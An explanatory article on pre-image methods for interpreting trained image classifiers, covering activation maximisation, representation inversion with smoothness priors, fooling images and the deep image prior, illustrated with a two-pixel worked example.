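# Pre-image methods for visualising what a trained network has learned: deep image priors, inverse networks and plug-and-play generative priors

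## Networks, units and the search for an input

Researchers use pre-image methods to study what a trained neural network has learned. They pick something inside the network, such as one internal number or the whole output of one layer, and search for an input image that produces it. The image is evidence of what that part of the network responds to. Most of this work concerns networks that process photographs, since a person can look at the result and judge it. Many different images usually produce the same internal values, and most of them look like noise, so practical methods add a preference for natural-looking images, known as a prior. The prior can come from an untrained network, a network trained to reconstruct images, or a separately trained image generator.

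### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. It computes these scores through a chain of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear function. The multipliers are the network's weights. Training adjusts them over many labelled images until the right class tends to get the highest score.

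A unit is one number inside the network that a researcher can track from image to image, and its activation is its value for a given image. All of a layer's activations for an image x form the layer's representation of x, written Φ(x).

In the older vision networks most layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them and adds up the products. Negative totals then usually become zero. For filter k at position (i, j):

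$$a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v}w_{k,c}(u,v)\,X_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here X_c is one channel of the input (for a photograph, the red, green or blue values), w contains the filter's weights and b_k is a constant. The same filter applies at every position, so its outputs form a map with one number per position. This map is one channel of the new layer, and each number in it is a neuron. Researchers often sum or average a channel over all positions and treat the result as one unit.

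In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) examined a network typical of the period. It has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256, then a layer of 4,096 units that each take input from the whole layer below, then 1,000 class scores. They trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose yearly competition supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Its design follows AlexNet, which won that competition for Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton in 2012. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote of such networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that "there is no clear understanding of why they perform so well".

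### Why reading the weights is not enough

Anyone who runs a network can inspect every part of it, but the weights more or less show what a unit responds to only in the first layer. A first-layer filter multiplies red, green and blue values directly, so one can print it as a small colour picture and see, say, a diagonal edge.

This stops working in deeper layers. A filter that takes 64 channels as input has 64 grids of weights, and each grid multiplies the activations of a unit whose own meaning is unknown. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. They name this missing context as one obstacle, along with the number of connections and the fact that important interactions often run through several layers. Multiplying the layers' weights together can recover some of these longer interactions, but it can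 also mislead. They describe a unit in Google's InceptionV1 classifier (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so the unit appears unaffected by the fine-texture detectors that drive it.

The algebra of a very small network shows where the trouble lies. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, consider a second-layer unit h = vᵀs(Wx), where W holds the first layer's weights, v holds the unit's own weights and s is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends. A small change in the image changes h at the rate

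$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}=v^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(s(Wx)\,(1-s(Wx))\big)\,W$$

The middle factor depends on x and is close to zero for any first-layer unit that the current image puts on a flat part of the curve. The first-layer filters that matter to h therefore vary from image to image and cannot be determined from v and W alone. Voss and colleagues partly get round this by labelling hidden units with synthetic images, which they liken to automatic variable names. Their way of reading weights thus relies on the kind of pictures that pre-image methods produce.

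### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the image has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that value increases. For AlexNet-style networks that take images of 227 by 227 pixels, the gradient has 154,587 entries. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training by working backwards from the output, computes all of them in one pass.

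Training uses gradients to change the weights while the images stay as they are. Activation maximisation swaps the roles. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The search starts from random noise or a blank image. At each step it computes the activation a and its gradient, then moves every pixel in the direction that raises a, with ε setting the step size. It repeats this until the activation stops rising or it reaches a step limit. For a first-layer unit, whose input is a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient is the filter. Among images of a given overall strength, the one with the highest activation is a scaled copy of the filter, so the search finds the same pattern that can be read directly from the weights.

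The image's overall strength has to be limited, or the search could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed norm after every step. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a penalty and maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c is the score of class c for image I and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Neither method does much to make the image look natural. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows an image optimised, without any prior, for the "bell pepper" output of an AlexNet-type classifier. The classifier labels it a bell pepper, but it looks like high-frequency noise to a person.

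The search can maximise either a class's raw score, S_c, or its probability, which a classifier usually computes from the raw scores with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_i). Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score because a search can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others, and they got poor pictures when they tried the probability. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures from raw scores, but they leave open the possibility that the softmax is simply harder to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues point out a drawback of raw scores. An image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" will probably excite the "impala" unit too, perhaps even more strongly, so it may not show what the network uses to distinguish hartebeests from other classes. Maximising the probability targets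 that difference more directly.

### Real images or synthetic ones

A simpler way to characterise a unit is to look for real images that activate it. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and keep those with the highest activations, usually the top nine, as the unit's dataset examples. Hubel and Wiesel used a similar procedure in the 1950s, when they showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly at edges of a particular orientation.

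Dataset examples are natural images rather than products of an optimiser, but they are ambiguous. If a unit's top image shows a bird on a branch, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the unit may be responding to either the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack an image that would show which. Erhan and colleagues had already pointed out that it is unclear how many images to keep and how to work out what they have in common.

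A synthetic image starts with nothing in it, so whatever appears is there because it raised the activation or because a prior put it there. Olah and colleagues' main reason for optimising is that it therefore separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside the cause. If birds in the collection always sit on branches but the unit responds only to the bird, drawing a branch would not raise the activation. Nguyen and colleagues add that synthesis can work without the original training images, which may not be available, and that it allows more control over the content of the image.

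However, a search usually returns one extreme image, while a collection of real images is varied and includes some that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet for which the plain search produced the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. They then generated several images at once, adding a term that made the images differ, and some had no eyes. This suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples supported that interpretation, and included a spoon of roughly the right colour and texture. The first synthetic image was misleading, and correcting the interpretation took both synthetic and real images. Finding out whether synthetic images help people more than real ones requires experiments with human subjects, not just the argument about causes and correlates.

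### From spelling networks to ImageNet

The search for an input is nearly as old as backpropagation. In *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, Williams (1986) took a small network that mapped spelling to sound, fixed its weights and adjusted its inputs to try to recover the spelling of words from their phonemes. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) developed the method for arbitrary continuous networks. They searched for an input that minimised the squared error between the network's output and a chosen target, and proposed using the results to detect features and test a network's reliability. They also reported that the answer is not unique and depends on where the search starts, which has remained the central difficulty. In a Usenet post, *Re: Network Inversion*, Linden (1992) credited Williams with the first publication he had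 found and recalled his own experiments with Kindermann on handwritten digits. He noted that inversion also easily produced counterexamples very close to the boundary between two classes.

Erhan and colleagues applied the approach to hidden units in deep networks and named it activation maximisation. They trained their networks without labels, some on 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and others on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starting images per unit and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. When they fed each unit's pattern to the other units, the unit it came from usually responded most strongly. But with patches of 20 by 20 pixels, different starting images led to different patterns. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were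 so simple, and doubted that a single image could characterise a unit when the inputs were larger.

Simonyan and colleagues say they were the first to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers. Each labelled class has its own output, which made it easy to choose a unit. They started from a blank image and added the average training image back at the end. The results are somewhat recognisable, though each image mixes several aspects of a class's appearance.

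Many of the experiments that followed used AlexNet or VGG, a deeper stack of small convolutions that Simonyan and Zisserman published in 2014. More recent ones often study networks that learned without a fixed list of classes. DINO, a method from Meta, trains an image network without labels by making its outputs agree across different crops of the same photograph. CLIP, from OpenAI, trains an image network together with a text network so that a photograph and its caption receive similar representations. Many of these newer networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. The same basic search also works on transformers. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied it to three convolutional classifiers and one vision transformer, treating one internal dimension, pooled over all patches,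 as the transformer's equivalent of a channel. All four networks produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug", though the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines.

### When a neuron is the wrong unit

A single neuron or channel is not always a sensible thing to visualise. Olah and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such neurons "polysemantic" and suggest that combinations of neurons are sometimes better to analyse. A combination is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and one can run the same search on it, but choosing the direction is difficult. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, random directions often give interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons do.

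A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns a set of directions from the data. In its common form it turns a layer's representation into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the representation from that list:

$$f=\max\big(0,\;W_e\Phi(x)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat\Phi(x)=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖Φ(x) − Φ̂(x)‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f, which keeps most of them at zero. Each entry of f corresponds to a sparse autoencoder feature, whose direction is a column of W_d. A feature is meant to represent one concept more cleanly than a neuron does, but training does not guarantee this. A pre-image method can treat the feature like any other unit. Its activation has a gradient with respect to the pixels, through the network and the small encoder, so the search can run as before.

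The search will nearly always find an image that strongly activates the chosen unit. Pre-image methods are meant for the harder task of finding which images recognisable to a person that part of the network responds to, and so what the network has learned.

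## Pre-images and natural pre-images

For a photograph x₀, the pre-image of its representation is the set of all inputs that give the same representation:

$$\{x:\Phi(x)=\Phi(x_0)\}$$

The pre-image of a photograph's representation is the set of all inputs that the network maps to that representation, so it always includes the photograph itself. For a single unit, the pre-image of an activation c is the set of inputs x for which a(x) = c.

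The size of the set of pre-images depends on the layer. AlexNet's input has 154,587 colour values, and its first convolutional layer turns them into 290,400 numbers (96 channels with 55 by 55 positions each), which are usually enough to determine the image almost completely. The later layers of 4,096 units place only 4,096 conditions on the input, so there are typically about 150,000 independent ways to change the pixels slightly without changing the representation. Units at zero loosen the conditions further, because every negative total gives zero.

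Most of these inputs look like noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, therefore proposed restricting the search to the set 𝒳 of natural images. What remains is the natural pre-image:

$$\{x\in\mathcal X:\Phi(x)=\Phi(x_0)\}$$

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, give two reasons for restricting pre-images to natural-looking images. People run these networks on natural images and have little reason to care how they behave on other inputs. The restriction also restores some of the low-level detail that a classifier discards but a viewer needs. That detail comes from an assumption about what photographs look like, so it is not evidence about the network.

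Nobody can list all the natural images in the set 𝒳 or write a formula for it, so practical methods use a rough approximation. A made-up example small enough to solve by hand shows what can go wrong.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the unit computes a(x) = x₁ + x₂. Suppose also that only three natural images exist.

| Natural image | Probability | Activation |
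|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.7 | 0 |
| (2,0) | 0.2 | 2 |
| (0,2) | 0.1 | 2 |

The pre-image of the activation 2 is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2. The natural pre-image contains only two points, (2,0) and (0,2). Of the natural images with activation 2, two thirds are (2,0) and one third are (0,2).

Gradient descent can find an input with activation 2 by minimising (x₁ + x₂ − 2)². Both pixels have the same gradient, so every step changes them equally and the difference x₁ − x₂ stays the same. From a blank image, the search ends at (1,1), which is not a natural image. From (0.5, 0.1), it ends at (1.2, 0.8). It reaches the natural image (2,0) only if the first pixel starts out brighter than the second by 2. A penalty on the image's overall strength also leads to (1,1), because that image has the smallest x₁² + x₂² on the line, 2 compared with 4 for either natural image.

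Activation maximisation goes wrong in another way. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 2, the search ends at (2,2), with activation 4. No natural image has an activation above 2, so the natural pre-image of 4 is empty. This image correctly shows that brightening either pixel raises the activation, but it also suggests that the unit responds to two bright pixels together, a combination that no natural image contains.

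### Fooling images

Searches on real classifiers find equally unnatural images. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) looked for images that a classifier labels with high confidence (the softmax probability of the class). Most of its experiments used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm repeatedly picks an image from a collection, alters it at random and keeps the new version if it scores higher for some class than any earlier image.

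Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways. In the first, the algorithm altered pixel values directly. In the second, it altered a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric and repeating patterns. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this second representation to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, so the researchers had hoped for recognisable images too.

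They called the resulting images fooling images. On a network for handwritten digits, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, with images that look nothing like digits. ImageNet was harder when the algorithm worked on pixels directly. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had images at 99% or more. With the pattern-producing representation, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The same AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so confidence alone cannot separate fooling images from real ones. Gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average training image plus a little noise, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable results.

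These images do contain information about the network. Someone who knows the label can often find parts of the object, such as orange on blue for a starfish, red stitching on white for a baseball, or a grid of buttons for a remote control. Many images repeat one pattern, and when Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. Some of the patterns also carry over to other networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random weights, gave about 64% of the images the same top label, although both networks were at least 99% confident on only about 6%.

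Nguyen and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what classifiers learn. A classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label y given an image x. This requires boundaries between classes, and the region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part that training images occupy. The classifier assigns high confidence to an image deep inside the region even if the image resembles no photograph. A model that also learned p(x), the probability of the image, could discount such images. A prior supplies a rough version of p(x).

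Later theory supports part of this account. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that networks whose non-linear function sets negative totals to zero (a ReLU) almost always give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. These networks are linear in pieces. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the input eventually enters a last piece, where every class score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the top score and the rest usually keeps growing, and the softmax turns it into a probability close to 1. Pixel values have limits, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the data, and the result explains a general tendency rather than any particular fooling image.

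Images made by gradient ascent contain a lot of fine-grained noise, and *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones. Backpropagation through such a layer produces a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and the search adds this pattern to the image at every step. Olah and his co-authors say they do not fully understand the effect. They also report that a long enough search usually produces some of what the unit detects, though the noise dominates the image.

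Training a network to reject fooling images helped for ImageNet but not for digits. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network and evolved new images against it. For digits, 15 rounds of this made no lasting difference. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, apparently because the new network had learned to recognise the style of the pattern-producing representation. The new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the extra class.

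Changing the search is more useful for visualisation. When Nguyen and colleagues shrank the pixel values slightly at each step of gradient ascent, the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence was still 98.6%. With more blurring, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures were clearer.

### The regularised objective

Mahendran and Vedaldi put this compromise into a single formula. Their search minimises the sum of two penalties, which form the prior, and a loss, which measures how far the image is from having the wanted representation Φ₀:

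$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;R_\alpha(x)+R_{TV}(x)+C\,\ell(\Phi(x),\Phi_0)$$

For inversion the loss is the squared distance between the two representations, relative to the size of the target:

$$\ell(\Phi(x),\Phi_0)=\frac{\lVert\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert\Phi_0\rVert^2}$$

It is zero for every member of the pre-image, so the loss alone cannot favour one member over another. The penalties do that.

The first penalty keeps pixel values in a normal range. For an image of height H and width W, where x(v,u,k) is the value of colour channel k in row v and column u after subtracting the average colour, it is

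$$R_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{HW\,B^{\alpha}}\sum_{v,u}\Big(\sum_k x(v,u,k)^2\Big)^{\alpha/2}$$

The constant B = 80 is a typical length for a pixel's colour vector, and α = 6. The penalty is therefore 64 times larger for a pixel at twice the typical length, and almost zero for one at half the length. Mahendran and Vedaldi also forbid any length above 2B. They kept the gradual penalty because many pixels ended up at the hard limit when it was used alone. Setting α = 2, replacing the loss with a class score and removing the rest of the prior gives essentially the formula that Simonyan and colleagues had used.

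The second penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV}(x)=\frac{1}{HW\,V^{\beta}}\sum_{v,u,k}\Big(\big(x(v,u{+}1,k)-x(v,u,k)\big)^2+\big(x(v{+}1,u,k)-x(v,u,k)\big)^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

V is a typical difference between neighbouring pixels. The exponent β sets how large the penalty is for sharp edges. Suppose the brightness has to rise by 10 along a row of pixels. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and still 10 for the ten steps.

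The usual choice in image processing is β = 1, because it tolerates edges. For pre-images, however, it produced isolated spikes. Layers that skip or pool positions constrain the image mainly at scattered points, and with β = 1 the way to satisfy those constraints with the smallest penalty is to confine each change to a tiny spot around the point. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on β = 2, which removes the spikes but makes the image blurrier. *Feature Visualization* criticises all such penalties for this, because they suppress real edges along with the noise. Some later methods search over an image's Fourier frequencies, or only their phases, instead of its pixels.

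Jitter is a third part of the prior, though it has no term of its own. Before each step, the algorithm shifts the image horizontally and vertically by a random number of pixels, then computes the loss. A fine pattern that excites the network only when it lines up with the positions a layer samples loses its effect after a shift, while a larger shape mostly keeps it. Mahendran and Vedaldi, who took the idea from Google's 2015 "Inceptionism" work, set the range of shifts to about a quarter of the distance between a layer's sampled positions. For the last layers of AlexNet that distance is 32 pixels, so the shifts go up to 7 pixels. For the first layer it is only 4 pixels, so there is no shift. Jitter made the biggest difference in activation maximisation, where it produced larger and crisper structures in their pictures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output.

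The constant C sets the balance between loss and prior. A larger C gives a closer match to Φ₀ and reduces the influence of the prior. The other constants scale each term to a value near 1 for a reasonable image, so only C needs to change from layer to layer. For AlexNet, C was 300 up to the third convolutional layer, then 100, then 20, and 1 from the final pooling layer on.

In the two-pixel example, with x₁² + x₂² as the only penalty and 2 as the target, the search minimises C(x₁ + x₂ − 2)²/4 + x₁² + x₂², and both pixels end at C/(C + 2). With C = 1 the result is (0.33, 0.33), whose activation of 0.67 is far from the target. With C = 100 it is (0.98, 0.98), whose activation of 1.96 is close to the target. A larger C brings the result nearer to the pre-image, but here the search approaches the same member, (1, 1), whatever the value of C.

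The search starts from random noise and runs for 300 steps. Inversion then runs for 50 more steps without jitter. The search uses nothing from the original photograph except Φ₀. Smoothness and a limit on brightness contain no information about foxes, so if a recognisable fox appears, its shape must have come from the representation.

### From inversion to activation maximisation and caricature

The same algorithm produces other kinds of picture when the loss changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi replace the distance with an inner product:

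$$\ell(\Phi(x),\Phi_0)=-\frac{1}{Z}\,\langle\Phi(x),\Phi_0\rangle$$

Φ₀ is now a list of weights that specifies which units to activate. With a 1 for one unit and 0 for all the others, minimising the loss maximises that unit's activation, which is activation maximisation. Z is a scaling constant. For a unit in a convolutional network, it is calculated from the unit's highest activation on a set of real photographs and the size of the image area that feeds into the unit. Without such scaling, the same C would make the prior strong for one unit and weak for another.

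Inversion ends when the image reaches the pre-image, but this loss has no natural stopping point. The range penalty therefore matters more here, particularly in networks without normalisation layers, because such layers would cancel an increase in contrast alone.

For a caricature, the weights come from a photograph and the search starts from that photograph instead of noise:

$$\Phi_0=\max\{0,\Phi(x_0)\}$$

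Caricature strengthens whatever combination of units the photograph already activates. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied it to a picture of a red fox, using VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet with more filters. For the first layers, the colours became more saturated. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth round shapes, and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below, produced several fox heads, some of them in the background where the photograph had none. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, a caricature of (2,0) brightens the second pixel until the image is (2,2), because the unit responds equally to both pixels and its weights contain no information about which was bright.

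A target can also cover just part of a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi multiply the difference Φ(x) − Φ₀ by a mask of ones and zeros, so that only chosen units count towards the loss. When they inverted only the central 5 by 5 positions of a layer, the reconstruction showed only the image area that influenced those positions, and the penalties left the rest blank. In some cases this area was clearly smaller than the network's design would allow. AlexNet's early layers have two separate groups of channels. Inverting each group alone showed that one carries mainly colour and the other mainly brightness and sharp edges, a split that arose in training without being specified.

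### How accurate the inversions are

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested their method on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed representation that predates deep learning. HOG divides an image into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction within a cell. They rebuilt HOG as a convolutional network so that they could compute its gradient by backpropagation. They then compared their search with HOGgle, a system trained to predict an image from its HOG representation. The reconstruction error, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, was 60.1% for HOGgle and 36.6% for their search. Their 2014 paper gives 66% and 28% for the same comparison, but it divides the error by the typical distance between two photographs' representations, so those figures are on a different scale.

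HOGgle took two or three seconds per image, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took a minute on the same processor. The error compares representations, not images. The search directly reduces this error for each image, whereas HOGgle makes a single prediction, so the result is better evidence of accuracy than of which pictures are more useful. The HOGgle paper also reports a direct search, which did no better than HOGgle itself. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their different result to their choice of penalties and to having exact derivatives.

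Some of the error depended on the representation. Standard HOG assigns each edge to a single direction. Dividing each edge between the two nearest directions reduced the error of the same search from 36.6% to 11.6%.

They had expected AlexNet to be much harder to invert. With C large enough, the error stayed between 10% and 20% even for the deepest layers. They also inverted 24 photographs from 24 random starting points each. Except with C = 1, the errors for each photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less. The runs therefore seem to have found different but about equally good members of the pre-image, and the variation among the reconstructions does not come from some searches getting stuck.

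A strong prior increases the error more at shallow layers than at deep ones. In the 2014 paper, making the total-variation penalty 100 times stronger raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8% at the first convolutional layer, but only from 5.3% to 8.5% at the final layer of class scores. A deep layer's pre-image is so large that it contains smooth images as well as noisy ones, and the noisy ones are just as easy to find. With a much weaker penalty, the inversions of the deep layers were still very accurate but barely resembled natural images.

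An error of 10% or 20% is hard to interpret, so Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked how often AlexNet gave a reconstruction the same label as the original photograph. With a suitable C for each layer, the share stayed above 0.8 in most cases. Matching labels do not show that the pictures are natural, since fooling images also get the intended label.

Thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research compared pairs of reconstructions to test whether the prior makes pictures easier to understand. Both pictures in a pair came from the same photograph and the same layer, but they used different strengths of prior, which could be none, weak (C = 100) or strong (C = 1). The participants chose the picture whose content was easier to understand. They preferred at least some regularisation at all four layers tested, and clearly preferred the strong setting for the deepest. The study is small, and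 a picture that is easy to understand can still give a wrong idea of what the network responds to.

### What survives at each depth

Reconstructions of the red fox from the first few layers of every network were nearly identical to the photograph. Those from the later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy but still showed the same fox in its original position. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers were arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Even the final 1,000 class scores, which are meant to identify a category, retained some details of the individual image. The networks also preserved distinctive features of an abstract painting, although ImageNet has no class for such pictures.

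The later VGG network with 16 weight layers lost information more gradually than AlexNet. Reconstructions from its fifth group of convolutional layers looked about as abstract as those from AlexNet's fifth layer, despite the many extra layers, and showed the fox's nose and eyes more accurately. Some deep reconstructions had large green areas, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks rather than the prior. Reconstructions from different starting points differed in pose and layout, and these differences are evidence of what the network ignores.

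A detail that appears in both the photograph and its reconstruction is good evidence that the layer retains it, but a missing detail is weaker evidence that the layer has discarded it. Mahendran and Vedaldi used C = 300 for the early layers of AlexNet and C = 1 for the last ones, so the prior gets stronger with depth as the reconstructions get vaguer. Some of that vagueness may come from the stronger prior. Using one value of C for every layer would not solve the problem, because a strong prior spoils the early reconstructions and a weak one turns the deep ones into noise.

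### What smoothness leaves out

Activation maximisation shows the limits of these penalties more clearly than inversion, because its target does not come from a photograph that could supply a layout. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised the class outputs for goose, black swan, tree frog and cheeseburger in three networks. Parts of each object were easy to identify but were scattered around the image. The patterns for middle-layer units, which they deliberately did not select for being easy to interpret, grew more complex with depth and mostly had no clear meaning.

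Researchers disagree about why the objects come out in pieces. Mahendran and Vedaldi take the fragments as a sign that the networks are highly tolerant of changes in pose and of partly hidden objects. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations for "bell pepper" images that show several pieces of pepper spread across the picture. The network may have learned only local features such as shiny green skin, or the search itself may be the cause, because pixel-by-pixel changes do not easily coordinate distant parts of an image and adding another patch of skin is an easy way to raise the activation. They point out that total variation, blurring and jitter match only the local statistics of natural images. Starting from an average of real photographs, or favouring changes near the centre, made the images somewhat more coherent but also added settings to choose by hand.

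Smoothness penalties and jitter also fail to single out the natural images in the two-pixel example. On the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, the squared difference between the pixels is 0 at (1,1) and 4 at both natural images, so a smoothness penalty picks the wrong image, just as the penalty on size does. Jitter that swaps the pixels doesn't help, because their sum stays the same. In the natural images with an activation of 2, exactly one pixel is bright. A prior's preference for one bright pixel over two dim ones must come from those images or from another source that favours the same pattern.

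## The deep image prior, an untrained network used as a prior

Total variation and jitter act on an image whose pixels the search can change individually. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) drops the penalties and generates the image with an untrained convolutional network, so the search changes the network's weights instead of the pixels. Because the network has never processed a photograph, any preference for natural-looking images must come from its design and from the way the search proceeds.

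### Adjusting weights instead of pixels

The network under study, Φ, keeps its trained weights throughout. The untrained network f turns a block of random numbers z into an image, and its weights θ determine which image:

$$x=f_\theta(z)$$

To invert a representation Φ₀, the algorithm fills z with random numbers and leaves them fixed. It also gives θ random starting values. At each step it computes the image, runs it through Φ and measures the squared distance to Φ₀. Backpropagation takes the gradient back through Φ to the pixels, as in any pre-image search, and then on through f to the weights. The algorithm changes θ to reduce the distance and repeats:

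$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\lVert\Phi(f_\theta(z))-\Phi_0\rVert^2,\qquad x^*=f_{\theta^*}(z)$$

For activation maximisation, the search instead looks for weights θ that maximise one unit's activation on the image f_θ(z). In both cases, each new picture needs a new search from new random weights.

The settings appear in the longer journal version, *Deep Image Prior* by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2020). The block z has the same height and width as the image, with 32 channels of values between 0 and 0.1. The network f has an hourglass shape. Its first half shrinks the input in several stages and its second half enlarges it, with a few skip connections that pass information directly from one half to the other. Inversion ran for 3,100 steps on AlexNet and 10,000 on VGG-19, a version of VGG with 19 weight layers, and took several minutes per image.

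### Why the search finds natural images first

The default version of f has two million weights, about 13 times the number of colour values in AlexNet's input. With that many weights, it can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise.

The network f fits some images faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to four targets by minimising ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the photograph, with or without added noise, than for the shuffled pixels or pure noise. They also fitted f to a photograph damaged by JPEG compression. After 2,400 steps f had recovered most of the picture without the blocks and halos that compression leaves, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced those as well.

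Early stopping uses this difference. If the search ends before f fits the noise, the result contains mostly the structure that f fits quickly. In effect, the search is limited to images that f can produce with weights fairly close to their random starting values.

It is hard to know when to stop training. In their review *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) point out that the error on the target keeps falling while the picture gets worse, so the error cannot be used to choose when to stop. The best stopping point depends on the task, the network, the amount of noise and the optimiser. One rule is to stop when successive pictures vary least, which works well for removing noise from photographs but can do badly on CT scans.

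Inverting a representation differs somewhat from removing noise. Every member of the pre-image has zero error, so it matters most which member the search reaches, and the search's path through the weights determines that.

Some of f's biases are visible before any fitting. With random weights and random z, Ulyanov and colleagues got images with coherent shapes and a distinctive palette, even though the numbers in z were independent of one another. They speculate that this happens because a convolution applies the same filters everywhere, which makes different parts of an image resemble each other. An hourglass network with skip connections does this at several scales, and natural images also have repeated structure at several scales.

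The choice of network strongly affects the result. On a set of photographs with real camera noise, the hourglass network reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of closeness to the clean image) of 41.95 decibels. A U-Net, a similar design with wider skip connections, reached 35.05, and a ResNet-style network reached 31.95. Choosing the architecture of f therefore means choosing a prior by hand, much like choosing the exponent in total variation. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) likewise groups untrained networks with older methods that rely on broad properties such as smoothness, because these networks do not model any particular collection of images.

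### The two-pixel example

A very simple parametrisation can stand in for f in the two-pixel example:

$$x_1=2\theta_1,\qquad x_2=\theta_2$$

Every image is still reachable, since θ₁ = x₁/2 and θ₂ = x₂ produce it. The search starts at θ = (0,0), a blank image, and minimises (2θ₁ + θ₂ − 2)². The gradient for θ₁ is always twice the gradient for θ₂, so θ₁ grows twice as fast. A change in θ₁ also changes its pixel's value by twice as much as the same change in θ₂ would change the second pixel's. The first pixel therefore brightens four times as fast as the second, and the search ends at the image (1.6, 0.4), where the activation is 2.

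The same search over pixels ended at (1,1). The unit, target and starting image are unchanged, so the difference comes only from the parametrisation. The new result is much closer to the natural image (2,0), though still not a natural image itself. If the factor of 2 were applied to the other pixel, the search would end at (0.4, 1.6). The factor contains no information about the unit, and it helps only because one natural image happens to be bright in the pixel that changes faster.

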